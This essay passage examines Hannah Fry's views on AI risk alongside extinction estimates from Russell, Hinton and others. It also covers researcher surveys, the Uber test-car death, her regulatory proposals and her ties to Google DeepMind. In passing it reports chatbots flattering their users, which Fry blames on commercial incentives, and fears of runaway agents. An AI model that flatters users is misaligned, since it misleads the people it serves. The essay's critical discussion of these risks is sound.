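Russell thinks that control of the planet depends above all on intelligence, and that companies are giving that control away. In StationLM's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, a digest of a podcast interview, he says that greed is driving them to run a risk of extinction "worse than playing Russian roulette", even by the estimates of the people building the technology. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives about a 17 per cent chance of death. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent.

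People in this camp can put extinction first without thinking it likely. The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026), who says he is very unsure how worried to be, calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if researchers could reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of one percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Gowers used to argue that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone, which is close to Fry's point that AI is not a creature. He now counts his old argument among the first that occur to people, and says those who have studied the subject have long had replies to it.

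The science writer Philip Ball, who is in the other camp, accepts that the people who issue these warnings mostly mean them, but he thinks that their figures have no basis and that journalists fail to challenge them. He thinks the dangers that urgently need laws are fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Talk of extinction may distract from all of these, whether or not anyone intends it to. It may also help to sell AI, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a second article by Ball, argues that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

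Fry is closer to Ball in how she ranks her concerns. She said much the same about salesmanship in 2018, and she too wants people to stop thinking of AI as a being with a will of its own. They disagree about whether fear does any good. Ball treats public attention as limited, so an hour of television about extinction takes time away from covering fraud. Fry, in her Y2K argument, assumes that worry leads to useful work. Either could be right, depending on what the worry is about. Fear of runaway agents could lead to better security, which would also help against criminals, whereas fear of a godlike machine might only leave people feeling helpless.

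She is further from Russell and Hinton, but it is hard to say how far because she does not estimate the chance of extinction in these interviews. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Fry could reasonably say the same. Her February interviews also came before the September 2026 argument, in which an Anthropic researcher estimated the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade and mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, as Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported.

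A survey of AI researchers seems at first to support Ball. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Another 4 per cent worried about aligning or controlling AI, and many researchers think a failure to do so is how extinction would come about. Including these answers brings the share to at most 7.4 per cent.

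Even fewer respondents in the same survey, only 0.5 per cent, named Fry's own fear, anthropomorphism. A broader category that included changes to relationships and social norms reached 5.2 per cent. If a low rank showed that a danger was unimportant, both the danger Fry sees in chatbots and the extinction Russell warns of would be unimportant.

A researcher's main worry doesn't show how likely they think it is, though. One researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but name fraud as their main worry, because fraud happens every day and extinction may never happen. Another might put the chance at 1 per cent and still name extinction, because everyone would die. The survey would count only the second as worried about existential risk, although the first thinks extinction is ten times more likely. The 3.4 per cent figure is evidence of what worried researchers most in 2025,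 and it is compatible with Hinton's estimate of the probability or with one close to zero.

Science Focus asked Fry almost the same question, what scared her most, and her answer was about human connection. Someone could give that answer whether they accepted Hinton's figure or thought extinction impossible.

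## Public understanding, company safeguards and her own independence

Fry told BBC Science Focus in February 2026 that the AI revolution "should be something that's done with us, and not to us". She was explaining why she thought *AI Confidential* should include the scene in which she cries about her father. Later in the interview she said people should worry about AI, because without worry "nothing's going to change".

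She had used nearly the same words in November 2024, when she was about to join Cambridge. While discussing AI and automated decisions, the university's online mathematics magazine, Plus, quoted her hope that people would feel "this is being done with them, rather than to them". It isn't certain that "this" meant AI. When Plus's *Living proof* (2025) returned to the interview, the editors replaced the word with "mathematics". The 2026 version is clearly about AI.

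Neither version settles how much say the public would have. People may feel included because a company has explained its decisions well, even if they could not have changed any of them. One of Fry's own projects gave people more say. For a 2018 BBC documentary about pandemics, she ran an experiment in which residents of a British town agreed to let researchers track their phones for a day. Scientists used the data when Covid arrived, according to Jackson (2026), in *2026 Leelavati Prize*. The residents were free to refuse, but people usually can't stop an employer from replacing them with software, however well they understand it.

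In July 2026, Fry won the Leelavati Prize, the International Mathematical Union's award for raising public awareness of mathematics. In an interview about the award, Plus' *The Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026), she talks about the value of a "mathematically literate society" and says that MPs need to feel the worth of mathematics "in their bones", but she does not discuss the risks or regulation of AI. Plus' *Hannah Fry wins Leelavati Prize* (2026) says that the magazine is researching mathematics communication and AI with her, but gives no findings.

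She also said in the interview that she did not think attitudes to mathematics could be fixed in one generation, but she expects AI to bring seismic changes within five to ten years. If she is right about both, voters and MPs will face those changes with roughly the understanding they have now, and much will depend on what companies and governments do in the meantime.

### What she asks of companies and governments

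Her most specific request to companies is that they recognise when a user shows "signs of distress or addiction" during a conversation. She did not tell Science Focus what the software should do next, or who would check that it worked. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people towards professional care, according to a caption at the end of the first episode of her BBC 2 series. Andrew Basden, a retired professor of information systems, recorded the caption in his hasty notes on the series, dooy.info's *BBC 2 Series on AI with Hannah Fry*.

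Addiction will be harder for companies to tackle than distress. A company loses little by giving a suicidal user a helpline number, but it has a commercial incentive to keep a compulsive user talking to its chatbot. Fry blames the same incentive for sycophancy, so it is odd that she leaves companies to provide the safeguard against addiction.

Fry thinks designers should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. According to *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, she sees redesigning whole systems as the only realistic defence, because individuals cannot protect themselves by being careful. She made a similar point to Nautilus in 2018, using the example of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It displayed its three best answers with a confidence rating for each, so people could see when an answer was uncertain. A chatbot could do this for factual questions, but the ratings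 would be less useful to someone who wants company, since there is no answer to rate.

The second episode of *AI Confidential* examines a design failure in Uber's test car. By Basden's account, the car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg about five seconds before the car hit her. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object, so it never determined that she was moving into the car's path. It settled on "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had not designed the system to recognise pedestrians away from a crossing. Fry responded that if the car is going to collide with something, "I don't care what it is". A more attentive safety driver might have saved Herzberg, but software that tracked her first and identified her later would have had several seconds to brake.

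She asked governments for more specific measures in 2018 than she has since. When she proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), she told Nautilus that ordinary people could not be expected to inspect code for fairness. She also rejected a code of conduct for data scientists to sign, because "It has to be a government, really, that does this". Her regulator would also protect companies' intellectual property, which might make them more willing to show it how their algorithms work.

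In August 2019 she proposed something closer to the code she had rejected. *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic* (Sample, 2019) reports her call for mathematicians and computer engineers to take an equivalent of the doctors' oath. They would promise to think hard about how people might use their work and to pursue only uses that at least did no harm to society. She said that medical students learn ethics from the first day, while in mathematics it is "a bolt-on at best". A reply in The Conversation pointed out that doctors must ultimately obey the law, whatever they swear. An oath could still be useful alongside a regulator, since a researcher can object long before there is a product to inspect, but it has little force if a colleague who has not taken it can pick up the same work.

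By July 2024 Fry was telling the Chartered IIA only that there were "legitimate concerns about safety and employment that governments need to understand and address", but she did not say how. In the same interview she also worried that organisations would take too big a risk by not using AI.

Fry is not known to have endorsed a particular AI law, a licensing scheme for advanced models or a pause in their development. Her 2018 proposal for an FDA for algorithms comes closest to licensing, because a company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. But she was referring to the algorithms of the time, and she does not seem to have developed a version for chatbots or agents.

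Others have made more specific demands. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that calls for government controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI (UnHerd, 2026). A BBC presenter has good reason to stay out of the argument over the bill, but worried people need to know what to ask for. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that the public should demand more from AI companies than promises of economic growth, and Fry could say at least that much without taking sides on the bill.

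### Does understanding improve people's judgement?

Fry's approach assumes that people who understand AI better will judge its risks better. One of her demonstrations shows how this can happen. In the 2019 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, broadcast on British television, she wheeled out 100 wrapped presents. Five contained phones and the rest satsumas or socks. A pretend scanner, supposedly 80 per cent accurate, had to find the phones.

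Suppose a machine checks 100 parcels, five of which contain a phone, and is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not a parcel contains a phone. It will pick out four of the five parcels with phones, but also 19 of the other 95. Only four of the 23 parcels it picks out, or about 17 per cent, will contain a phone. Anyone who follows this can see why a face-recognition system with an impressive accuracy figure may still flag mostly innocent people.

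Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a known answer, but a survey at Harvard shows how an hour of discussion can change such estimates. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

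*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. They also said how confident they were, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

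The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not move at all: 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The changes were largest among people who had known little about the subject. (The table leaves out the one person who had known nothing.)

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
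|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares treat this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs in response to the discussion. But a persuasive speaker would produce the same result whether or not he was right. The survey did not test what anyone had learnt, and nobody knows the correct probability, so it cannot show that the new estimates were better. The experts' change in the other direction comes from only two people.

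The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The survey had no control group of similar people who heard a different talk or no talk, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people or guessing which answer the organisers wanted. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who wrote up the results.

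The survey is therefore better evidence that public events can persuade newcomers than that they make people wiser. If a sceptic had given the talk, the same newcomers might have lowered their estimates. Fry reaches far more people than Soares did that evening, many of them new to the subject, so it matters who commissions her programmes.

### Working for Google DeepMind

Fry presents Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, whose credits end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". Some of her guests work for the company, even when the subject is whether to trust it. In *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), she talks to Anca Dragan, who leads the company's work on safety and alignment. The episode's description includes the question of how to prevent "existential threats" and lists two documents for further reading, both by Google DeepMind. In *The Balancing Act*, an episode about regulation, her guest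 is Nicklas Lundblad, the company's director of public policy.

Even if Fry pressed both guests hard, years of talking with one company's staff could have made her too ready to assume that AI companies are doing their best. She told Science Focus that companies know AI agents are a risk and are trying to reduce it "as much as possible". Her own series gives a reason to doubt that. A company can know about a risk, and even work on it, but still accept more of it to keep up with a competitor. Five months after its rival Waymo began its first public trial, Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according to Basden's notes. Robbie Miller, a manager who resigned over safety a few days before Herzberg's death, said Uber's leaders were afraid of falling behind.

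Her attitude to Google itself may have softened too. In 2018 she told Nautilus that she preferred Apple because it took privacy more seriously, and complained that Google "totally own your pictures". By July 2024 she was using Google's Gemini every day. But Gemini did not exist in 2018, and she still told the auditors to double-check its answers and never upload sensitive data.

There is also evidence that Fry has remained independent while working on DeepMind's podcast. She called for the ethical oath in August 2019, the month the podcast launched, and asked for restraint from researchers in technology companies as well as universities. Neither her comparison of AI to a spreadsheet nor her warnings about chatbots that flatter their users help to sell the technology. The podcast also covers awkward subjects, and in one episode Fry looks at racial and gender bias and the misuse of AI.

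She also has other employers. *AI Confidential* was part of a BBC week of programmes about AI, made in partnership with The Open University (2026). In the episode on driverless cars, Fry tells viewers that Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and interviews activists who disable Waymo's cars. The most damaging material concerns two of Waymo's competitors, Uber and Tesla, but their cars were the ones in the two fatal crashes the programme examined. Examples of Fry criticising Google DeepMind by name are harder to find.

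Fry has probably learned a good deal from being able to ask the people building these systems what they expect and what still doesn't work. Legg and Hassabis told her about weaknesses in their technology as well as its promise. Their candour is useful evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence that companies are reducing the risks as far as they can, because staff may believe this and be wrong, or may be unable to discuss evidence against it.

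In 2018 Fry suspected that people who warned of evil AI might be doing it for money. The same suspicion is fair when a company reassures the public about its own products. Her proposed regulator would have independently checked both kinds of claim. By that standard, the companies' efforts on agents should not have reassured her until somebody outside the companies had tested the results.
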